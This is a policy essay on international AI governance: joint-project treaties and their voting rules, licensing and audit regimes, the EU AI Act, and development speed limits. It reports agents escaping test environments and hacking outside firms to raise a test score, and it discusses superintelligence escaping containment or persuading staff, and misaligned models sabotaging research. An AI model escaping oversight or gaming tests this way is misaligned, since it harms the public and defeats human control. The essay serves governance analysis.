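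Intelsat's initial rules were also provisional, and the permanent agreement that replaced them in 1973 barred any country from casting more than 40% of the votes. Forethought's draft treaty is likewise meant to be interim, lasting until five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever comes first. But early control of AGI might let the United States dictate the permanent agreement, which early control of satellites did not. The interim rules would apply during the years when the project might build superintelligence, so the other members should probably bargain as if those rules were permanent.

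The project would have nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. China isn't a founder because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse. Forethought hopes China will join later, so it also leaves out Taiwan, even though TSMC is based there.

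Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. They would also have to accept oversight to check that an approved model isn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. A member could therefore get permission for a large model that didn't threaten to speed up AI development itself, so the project wouldn't have a complete monopoly. The threshold would start at the same level as Aguirre's cap, and the project could move it as methods improve.

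The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The aim is to get so far ahead of any competitor that the project could slow down, or stop for months at a time, when AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. This is close to the opposite of the consortium's plan to begin with existing models and expand slowly. It makes the early part of the project riskier so that the later part can be slower and, Forethought hopes, safer. Whether that is worth the added risk depends on whether the project actually slows down.

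Three safeguards would keep the United States from taking over the project. Half of the computing power would be on American territory and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a part, so nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine countries agreed.

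Cryptographers have known how to split a key in this way since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method in which any six of nine pieces recover the secret and any five reveal nothing. Among the founders, the Five Eyes countries would need at least one of the four chip countries to decrypt the weights, and the four chip countries could block decryption by acting together. The split key would protect stored copies, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to extract them from the machines. Chips that keep weights encrypted outside the processor would make this harder, though perhaps not for a state that had the hardware and plenty of time.

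Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop a training run that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress seems unlikely to fund the run on those terms. If several founders had to agree, the United States might secure the buildings before they reached agreement.

A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it stopped training frontier models and refrained from cyberattacks on members. It would then receive cheap but restricted access to the project's models over the internet, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that weren't in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Restricted access would let a country use a model without receiving the weights, so the project could share benefits without giving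 away the means to build a rival.

Forethought thinks the United States might agree because it would give up relatively little. It would share the cost, recruit foreign researchers more easily and get first access to chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold equipment, such as ASML's lithography machines. Forethought concedes that many such threats look unlikely today but expects them to become more believable if governments come to think AGI is close.

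### Counting the votes

The plan divides ownership into 100 points of equity. The United States receives 52, and the other eight founders share 15. Countries in good standing share 10, half divided equally and half by population. Later members, including companies and private investors, can buy the remaining 23 in stages.

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's draft treaty lists the major decisions that need more, including which company gets the contract, whose interests the AI must serve, when to deploy a model or release its weights, who is in good standing and whether to amend the treaty. The list doesn't include starting a training run, choosing its size, pausing it, moving the 10²⁷ threshold or approving a member's own run above it. A two-thirds majority would have to agree on a general policy for developing AI responsibly,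 but within that policy the United States could apparently decide on its own when to train the next model.

A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and, in the main proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. There are nine founders, so the United States would need five others to agree. It would also have a veto, because everyone else together holds at most 48 points.

How much voting support the United States needs from others depends on who buys the 23 points of equity. Companies and individuals who own equity share in the profits but can't vote, so if their points aren't counted, the American share of the votes rises.

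| Who holds the 23 points for sale | US share of the votes | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of them | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies buy all of them | 67.5% | None |
| Nobody has bought any yet | 67.5% | None |

If countries buy all the shares for sale, the United States and the eight other founders together have 67 points, just over the 66.7 they need. If one founder with an average-sized share disagreed, the others would need support from non-founding countries. If companies buy all the shares for sale, only 77 points carry votes, and the United States has 52 of them, which is more than two-thirds. It also has more than two-thirds on the first day, before anyone has bought a share, and would lose that majority only when other countries had bought more than one point.

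The reserved 10 points may not carry votes either, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board. Even India, the most populous country, would receive only about 0.9 points from the reserve if every country were in good standing. If none of those 10 points carried votes and companies bought all the shares for sale, the American share of the votes would be 78%.

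In these cases, only the required agreement of five other founders stops the United States from making major decisions alone. Forethought's main text includes that requirement, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Under the appendix, if companies' shares aren't counted, the United States could start the project with the power to rewrite the treaty by itself. This matters because Forethought wants the project partly to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence. The gap is probably an oversight, and could easily be fixed by restoring the founders' vote or by capping the American share, as Intelsat eventually did.

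### The place of China

A joint project stops a race only among the countries that join it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the US and China to jointly back one laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western companies, and calls a project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". Forethought proposes a middle option, in which China is invited to join under rules that others have written.

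As things stand, China would have little reason to accept. Unless it bought more, it would own less than 1% of the project, and its main rival would hold a majority. It could stay outside in good standing, but only by giving up frontier training while the United States and its allies built larger models than ever. The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat and helped set up a competing satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. That did no great harm, but a rival project racing towards superintelligence would defeat the purpose of a single joint project.

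*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. According to the paper, governments could be quick to use force in a crisis if they fear, even without justification, that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. An allied project that trained models ten times larger than any before would probably cause this fear. Including China as a full partner would avoid this problem, but the project would be harder to negotiate, and the partners would have to work together on a technology that each would like to control.

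### If nobody knows how to cross safely

A more basic objection applies even to a project that includes every major power. The case for a compute threshold is that nobody knows how to build AI safely beyond a certain point. If a model escapes human control, it makes no difference whether a company, an army or an international organisation trained it. If the threshold is so low that crossing it is surely safe, there is no safety reason to stop anyone from crossing, and states will want to cross it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, crossing isn't safe for the joint project either. So an exemption for one institution makes no sense wherever the threshold is set.

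The argument leaves out the possibility that the danger of a training run depends on how people carry it out. For illustration, a run might have a 1% chance of ending in disaster if a company hurries and a 0.1% chance if a careful team takes its time. There could be a range, between the levels that are safe for everyone and those that are safe for no one, in which only a very careful developer should work. Supporters of a joint project therefore need reasons to think that such a range exists and that their project would be the careful developer.

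One reason Miotti gives for the consortium is that it would have no competitors to race against. Hausenloy and colleagues add that competition rewards developers for giving models more computing power and connecting them to the internet, even when this makes them less safe. This is a good argument where the danger comes from haste or cost-cutting, because a monopoly can wait six months for a known precaution. But the objection is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Removing competitors gives researchers more time to find out, which helps only if they succeed. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a global project reduces the risk "only indirectly", by letting people devote enough resources to preparing for it.

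The project might also face pressure to move quickly. A secret project elsewhere could restart the race, as could better training methods that let others build powerful models below the threshold. Members would be waiting for medicines and economic growth, and shareholders in Intelsat for AGI would be waiting for profits. The companies the project hires might compete for the next contract. These pressures are milder than the present competition between companies, but a project that costs a trillion dollars would still be hurried.

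Supporters also expect better security, because a single guarded site could protect the model weights from theft much better than a dozen companies could. This would address much of the worry about misuse. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that countries could pool research on mathematical methods for verifying software, since all of them would benefit from better methods. These could remove some of the software flaws that attackers exploit.

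Security offers less protection against the model itself. Isolation from the internet would make it harder for a moderately capable model to copy itself elsewhere, and this might well be enough for the first models above the threshold. But a superintelligence might find flaws that no inspector had thought of, or persuade a member of staff to help it. The laboratory would also have to release some of the model's work to be useful, and people outside might not be able to check a complicated drug or program for hidden dangers. Even microbes, which can't plan an escape, get out of secure buildings. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England, one of the country's most secure facilities for animal diseases, probably through leaking drains.

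The most convincing reply is that the joint project could stop. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the consortium build nothing more capable until it had proved its current models safe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues write that if AI advanced quickly but nobody could reliably control it, even the joint laboratory would hold back from training the most powerful models it could. On this view, the objection is right in its central point that the project mustn't cross a dangerous line just because it is a joint project. It would cross only with evidence that doing so was reasonably safe for a developer with its precautions.

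If the project kept to this rule, it would at first look much like a halt. It would give up the benefits of more powerful AI until the evidence arrived, and supporters of a halt might have little to object to. But it would also have a laboratory with trained staff and a large stock of chips, ready for the day when someone decided that the evidence was good enough. The staff would have spent their careers preparing for that day, which is a reason to leave the decision to somebody else. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give it to a council outside the laboratory. Forethought's plan is weaker on this point, because one government could apparently start a training run by simple majority. Its larger runs would also begin before anyone had shown that they were safe.

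Bilge's ceiling deals with the problem differently. Companies have trained models of up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for years without losing control of one in a way that caused a catastrophe. This is some evidence that a careful laboratory could do the same, though better training methods now produce a more capable model from the same computation. But this record also makes the other half of the objection much stronger, because other developers will ask why only the joint laboratory may now work at that size if ordinary companies have already done so safely.

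The objection is also political. People may accept that nobody can build something because it could kill everyone. They may find it much harder to accept that it is too dangerous for them but that a group of more responsible countries will build it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also warns that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. Countries outside the founding group would have the least protection. Under Forethought's plan, they would stop their own frontier training in return for a share of the profits and a promise about their sovereignty. If the project built superintelligence, they would have no obvious way to make the founders keep that promise.

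## Licences for several developers, granted after audits

A licensing system would put every developer under the same rules, so no country would have to trust a privileged group with work forbidden to everyone else. Companies and governments could keep training above the threshold as long as they satisfied inspectors at each stage. Scholefield and colleagues proposed such a system, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in March 2025. They reject any exemption for an international research institute, so a joint laboratory would have to pass the same audits as a company.

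Licensing proposals differ most in when officials can refuse a licence. Some would let officials stop a training run, while others would let them act only when a developer wants to release the finished model, which the developer's staff may already have used for months.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The treaty would ideally cover both governments and companies, and both military and civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China joined. A compute threshold would trigger oversight, but they don't propose a figure. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold, decide which computation counts towards it and revise it over time. So governments wouldn't have to renegotiate the treaty whenever training methods improved, but they would sign it without knowing how much of their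 own industry it would cover.

A developer above the threshold would face audits of its models, its information security and its governance.

The model audit would combine evaluations with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Safety institutes or other public bodies would do part of this work, with deeper access than customers, who see only a model's output. With full access, a tester can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and can retrain it to find out what someone else could turn it into. Testing would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve, so an institute might catch a dangerous ability before training ends.

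The security audit would cover how the developer protects its weights, code and training data. Even if a model does well in its own audit, someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. In the governance audit, inspectors would check how the developer assesses risks and prepares for emergencies, and whether it has a "safety culture". The term comes from the nuclear industry, where staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit plants, read the procedures and interview employees about their attitudes to risk. Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits, since auditors in other dangerous industries already do similar work.

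Before a developer could carry on, the safety institutes should be convinced that its model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse. They could also ask for a safety case. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause.

An institute will often be neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it's dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues don't specify whether the developer may continue in that case, though this choice probably matters more than the exact threshold. If the developer has to wait, the treaty could stop most frontier work for years. If the developer may continue, the treaty adds little to existing voluntary testing beyond the power to stop work in an emergency.

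Negotiators would also have to decide whose finding can trigger a pause. If only the developer's home institute can call for one, each country polices itself. If any institute can, a Chinese official could stop an American training run, much as under Scher and colleagues' draft. In either case, the developer's home government would have to enforce the pause.

To catch developers who never apply for a licence, cloud providers would report how much computation their customers use, and governments would track chip sales and look for undeclared data centres. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out the on-site inspections, because rival states would distrust each other's inspectors.

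### Certifying countries instead of companies

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators meet them. Most developers would not face international inspectors. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if AI had helped to make the goods, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. The paper suggests that a few major countries could start the scheme and let the trade rules draw in the rest.

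A certified country might have to require three kinds of licence. One would cover each model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer would have to describe the data, training method and hardware before starting. The second would cover the company, which would have to show good security and a record of following the rules. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which couldn't serve unlicensed companies or projects. The 1,000-chip threshold dates from 2023 and now looks too high. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, so an unlicensed data centre just under the threshold could train a model that requires a licence.

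Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an institute that found a dangerous model through direct inspection could have that run stopped. The International AI Organization would instead judge whether the national regulator was able and willing to stop such a run, and would sanction the whole country if it wasn't. Aviation already works partly like this. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Mexico because its aviation authority fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2023, however safe their planes were.

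This kind of sanction is too slow for an emergency, because a training run could finish long before anyone reviewed the country's certificate. The national regulator would have to handle anything urgent.

Trager and colleagues accept this weakness mainly to protect secrets. Anyone who inspects a frontier developer closely enough to judge its safety is likely to learn how it builds its models, and an international body would employ people from rival states. Requesting a new standard could also reveal secrets. If a country's developers found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the international threshold should fall, but asking for the change would alert competitors to the discovery. A country might therefore recommend a standard without giving its reasons, much as governments pass intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources.

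Punishing a treaty violator takes effort, and each member would rather leave it to someone else. The trade rules could also address this problem by requiring countries to write the restrictions into their own laws before they are certified. Punishment would then be automatic, and a government would have to make an effort to withhold it. Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left, others might follow.

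They say little about whether anyone would dare to decertify a superpower. The threat should work well against a small country that wants to sell software abroad. But so many businesses now use American AI models that a ban on goods made using them would affect a large part of world trade. The countries with the most dangerous models would be the hardest to punish. The scheme also excludes military AI.

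### Amodei's aviation model

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes a national system based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate. Outside experts would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

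Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test exempts small companies, which would leave a large gap in a treaty. At the price and speed that Scher and colleagues give, a company could buy 1,000 H100s for about $31 million and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in four months without having to be audited.

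An independent evaluator would read the developer's full risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a verdict. Under Anthropic's list of remedies, a government agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The list does not include stopping a training run.

To prevent political abuse, Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could require the agency to go to court and could forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under the second safeguard, if neither the evaluator nor the developer reported a significant risk, the agency could not block the model even if its own experts disagreed, unless it could show that the evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access.

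OpenAI had published a rival plan eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in that plan can't block deployment, and most of what the plan needs to work doesn't exist yet.

Aviation rules are stricter than either plan in one respect, because an American manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to fly a prototype. Anthropic's plan would require developers to report on the riskiest models they use internally, but they wouldn't need permission before letting their staff use one.

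### The EU's powers since August 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, which is already law, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can also demand documents, order evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

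The EU's access rules go further than anything in Anthropic's framework. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for the weights, the source code and every kind of access the developer's employees have. Inspectors can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the inspectors tested. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the developer broke the law.

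So far the Commission has used these powers gently. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January because their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

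Those cases depend on how far the law applies inside a company. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. They don't need permission to train it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) shows that it is an open question whether the AI Act covers a model that only the developer's own staff use. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. The second exemption is significant, since OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

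A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules won't apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the European market. On that reading, the Commission could act only after the kind of accident that supervision should prevent.

| Proposal or law | Can officials block training? | Internal use? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
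| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Yes, with a pause | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Trager and colleagues | Yes, by refusing a licence | Data centres report high-risk uses | Yes, through the national regulator |
| Anthropic's framework | No | Developers report on it; the power to restrict it is unclear | Yes, perhaps only through a court |
| EU AI Act | No, but developers must notify | Disputed | Yes, within the EU |

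The proposals are weakest on internal use. Even under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a developer that had paused training might keep using its latest checkpoint to write code or design the next model, unless negotiators extended the pause to cover internal use.

### One model from plan to release

None of these systems covers every stage, but parts of them can be combined. Suppose an American company wants to train a general model with 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much as today's largest runs use. This would take roughly four months on 100,000 H100s.

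1. The company applies for a developer's licence and submits evidence of its security and past compliance. If the regulator refuses, no licensed data centre may serve the company.
2. It submits its plan for the run, including the data, the training method, the hardware and the risks it expects. The regulator can refuse, but it has little to go on because the model doesn't exist yet.
3. Private auditors inspect the company's security and governance. Scholefield and colleagues don't fix a date for this, but it should happen before training starts, because a partly trained model is already worth stealing. A bad report would give the regulator grounds to withhold permission.
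4. The safety institute tests a checkpoint every month, say, and examines the weights as well as the output. It can call for a pause each time.
5. The company finishes the model and its staff start using it. Nobody has a clear right to refuse at this stage.
6. The company applies to release the model. An independent evaluator reviews the risk report and the model, and the agency can block the release or ask a court to do so. The EU can separately keep the model off its own market.

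Regulators have the most power to prevent harm at the start, when they have the least evidence. By the end they can test the real model, but someone could already have stolen or misused it. Monthly tests are a compromise, and they put an institute under a lot of pressure. If a tester finds something odd in the third month, a pause could leave the chips in this example, worth about $3 billion, idle while the institute works out whether the problem is serious. The institute would need enough staff to investigate quickly, and enough political support to take longer when necessary.

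Step 5 gives the regulator no chance to refuse, but adding one would be fairly easy. The regulator could require approval before employees use a new model for anything beyond testing it, much as the FAA does for prototypes.

### Regulators who answer to politicians

Licensing depends on regulators being able to refuse a powerful company, or a government that wants the company to succeed. In China, the agencies that regulate AI answer to a government led by the Communist Party. Chinese regulators can be severe when the leadership wants. In November 2020, they halted the record share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder had criticised them in public. But China's AI rules are enforced selectively, in campaigns that follow political priorities. Its regulators might therefore overlook a training run that the leadership considered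 important, even though they could shut down a laboratory quickly.

Local governments may also obstruct audits. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Provinces now compete for AI companies and data centres, so their officials have similar reasons to delay an inspection or alter a report.

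Certification could rely less on a regulator's independence and more on its competence and outside checks. China's nuclear regulators aren't independent of the Communist Party, but they have a good reputation, and IAEA inspectors work alongside them. Certification could also consider how well a country's laws work, not just what they say. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which judges countries by results when it assesses their defences against money laundering.

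The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. China accepts them voluntarily, at sites it has offered. An AI treaty would need inspectors in the two leading powers, at the sites those powers would least like to open. Trade pressure might persuade China to accept this while it still depends on foreign chip technology, but that pressure will weaken as its own chip industry catches up.

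Western regulators have problems too. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work to certify the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The EU has fewer leading developers to protect, so it should find it easier to be strict, but President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws against American companies. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, is also understaffed. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

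### Tests that other countries can't repeat

Even an honest regulator has to convince foreign governments. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company and said a sign from the building's owner might be less credible. Yet Scholefield and colleagues expect that, because of security clearances, an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept its results.

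The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their countries are close allies. American officials would be much slower to accept a Chinese institute's word that a Chinese model was safe. Foreign testers could repeat some tests by sending questions to the model without receiving its weights. Those tests might show whether the model explains how to make a pathogen, but not what it could do after retraining. The host country would probably limit the number of questions, since a rival could use the answers to train its own model.

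The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on another country's regulator, and a partial remedy. European regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the plane. After the second crash, they grounded it before the FAA did and carried out their own review before letting it fly again. Governments could reserve the right to suspend and review AI models themselves, but they would need access to the models to review them. The EU has claimed a legal right of access to American models, though in early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to Anthropic and OpenAI.

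### What companies choose to show

Boeing also misled the FAA, admitting in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. AI developers know far more about their models than any inspector does, and they could submit a weaker version for testing or leave out an awkward result. They could also look for a lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

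The EU's rules address some of the other tricks. A developer that must give inspectors the same access as its own staff can't easily pass off a restricted version as the real model. Without logs of the inspectors' tests, it also can't learn which ones to prepare for. When the European Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in the past year.

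Hiding an entire model would be harder, because a large run occupies many chips for months. Trager and colleagues want regulators to be able to confirm that a run took place on the hardware the developer named. If a data centre was busy for six months and the declared work accounts for only four, the developer has to explain the other two. The declared work will never match the data centre's use exactly, since developers also run thousands of small experiments and serve customers from the same machines.

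A single bad test result leaves almost no trace of this kind. Often only the developer's employees will know about it, so an inspector may depend on one of them to come forward. Anthropic's framework would ban contracts that stop employees from reporting in good faith, and retaliation against those who do.

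## Limits on the speed of development

A licensing system works only if inspectors can finish testing one model before the developer moves on to the next. Supporters of a speed limit want to guarantee inspectors that time. Developers could keep working above the threshold, but only as fast as safety research and testing could keep up. Most of the detailed proposals date from the second half of 2026, and many are plans for American law that a treaty could later copy.

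### The case for slowing down

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should increase models' capabilities more slowly. He doesn't think this would have helped in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people in any serious way or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to prepare for dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can do these things, and researchers can learn from their failures. Amodei believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reached critical abilities.

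Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because companies use it to build its successors. Second, OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment. They had broken into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

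How much an extra year or two would help depends on how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too short. Nobody has a good way to measure the rate of progress in alignment, so neither side can cite one.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for frontier companies only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles:

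1. A company would assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do.
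4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The power to block training goes beyond Anthropic's own framework. The power over internal use would close the main gap in the licensing proposals.

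The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei accepts AI as a research assistant but calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped shape the next one.

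Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute. He would have an expert agency set the thresholds and proposes no values himself. The agency would have to decide how much extra safety matches a given gain in capability, although the two have no common unit. In an October statement reproduced in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company was still working out "if or how" to turn ideas like these into policy language.

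### What a waiting period does

Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each generation of models, and automation then cuts this to 20 days. Without a wait between generations, the company would move six times as fast. With a 90-day wait, a full cycle would shrink only from 210 days to 110, so the company would move less than twice as fast.

| Wait | Cycle when the work takes 120 days | Generations in two years | Cycle when the work takes 20 days | Generations in two years |
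|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 6.1 | 20 days | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 5.4 | 34 days | 21.5 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 4.1 | 80 days | 9.1 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 3.5 | 110 days | 6.6 |

A 90-day wait removes 43% of the generations when development is slow and 82% when it is fast. It therefore slows development most when safety researchers most need the time. It should also appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, since they would expect it to cause little delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this argument for a longer wait of the same kind.

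The table assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait, but Amodei's rule would bar only the new model from that work, so people and older models could continue it. Suppose the older model needs 120 days to develop a successor and the new one needs 20. By the end of a 90-day wait, the older model has done three-quarters of the work, and the new model finishes the rest in five days. The cycle takes 95 days instead of 110.

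The wait slows development even less in the next generation. Once the model that can develop a successor in 20 days has completed its wait, the company can use it to develop a new model every 20 days, even while the earlier successors are still waiting. The rule limits how quickly improvements can build on each other, but not how many models a company develops. Every model must be at least 90 days old before it can help with research, so a chain in which each model helps to develop the next can grow by only about four models a year. This still significantly slows runaway self-improvement, but by less than the table suggests.

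The wait also doesn't limit the size of each step. A company could spend the time collecting chips and then train its next model with ten times as much computation. It could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable" than the last. To prevent this, a law would need to compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait. It would also have to cover checkpoints, or a company could use a nearly finished model for research before the wait began.

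### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on future models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety work is exempt. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. A two-week wait would lengthen a 120-day development cycle by about 12%.

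Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. A single delay moves later models back by six weeks but doesn't change the rate of progress after that, whereas a wait applies to every new frontier model.

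Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Not all of his competitors slowed down with him, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, since one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

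### Stronger brakes

AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would make companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Companies could then build only four generations of models in three years if each generation helped to build the next, compared with about twelve under a 90-day wait. They would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, so society would see new abilities sooner relative to the company. The wait would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

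Another of the group's options would restrict how companies use their chips. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. With 5% of the chips, the four-month training run from the last section would take more than six years. The company could still earn money from its existing models, so this limit might cost it less than leaving the chips idle.

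Companies might call ordinary development "safety research" to get around this rule. AI Futures Project would therefore make them publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then pay for all of the work while its competitors could use the results.

The group prefers to limit risk directly, if competent assessors exist. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that risk to stay below a set level. A company could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. Setting a fixed share of computing power, by contrast, adds most of its extra time early, when the models are weaker and the time is less valuable.

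The group's example shows how much risk a speed limit might leave. In it, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if development runs at full speed, and about 40% if the government limits risk as far as it can while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the 40% risk comes to roughly 1% per company per month. These numbers are illustrative guesses, but someone who accepted them could reasonably conclude that the world needs a halt.

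### Speed limits between countries

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world might agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year, but they didn't propose a rate or a way to measure it.

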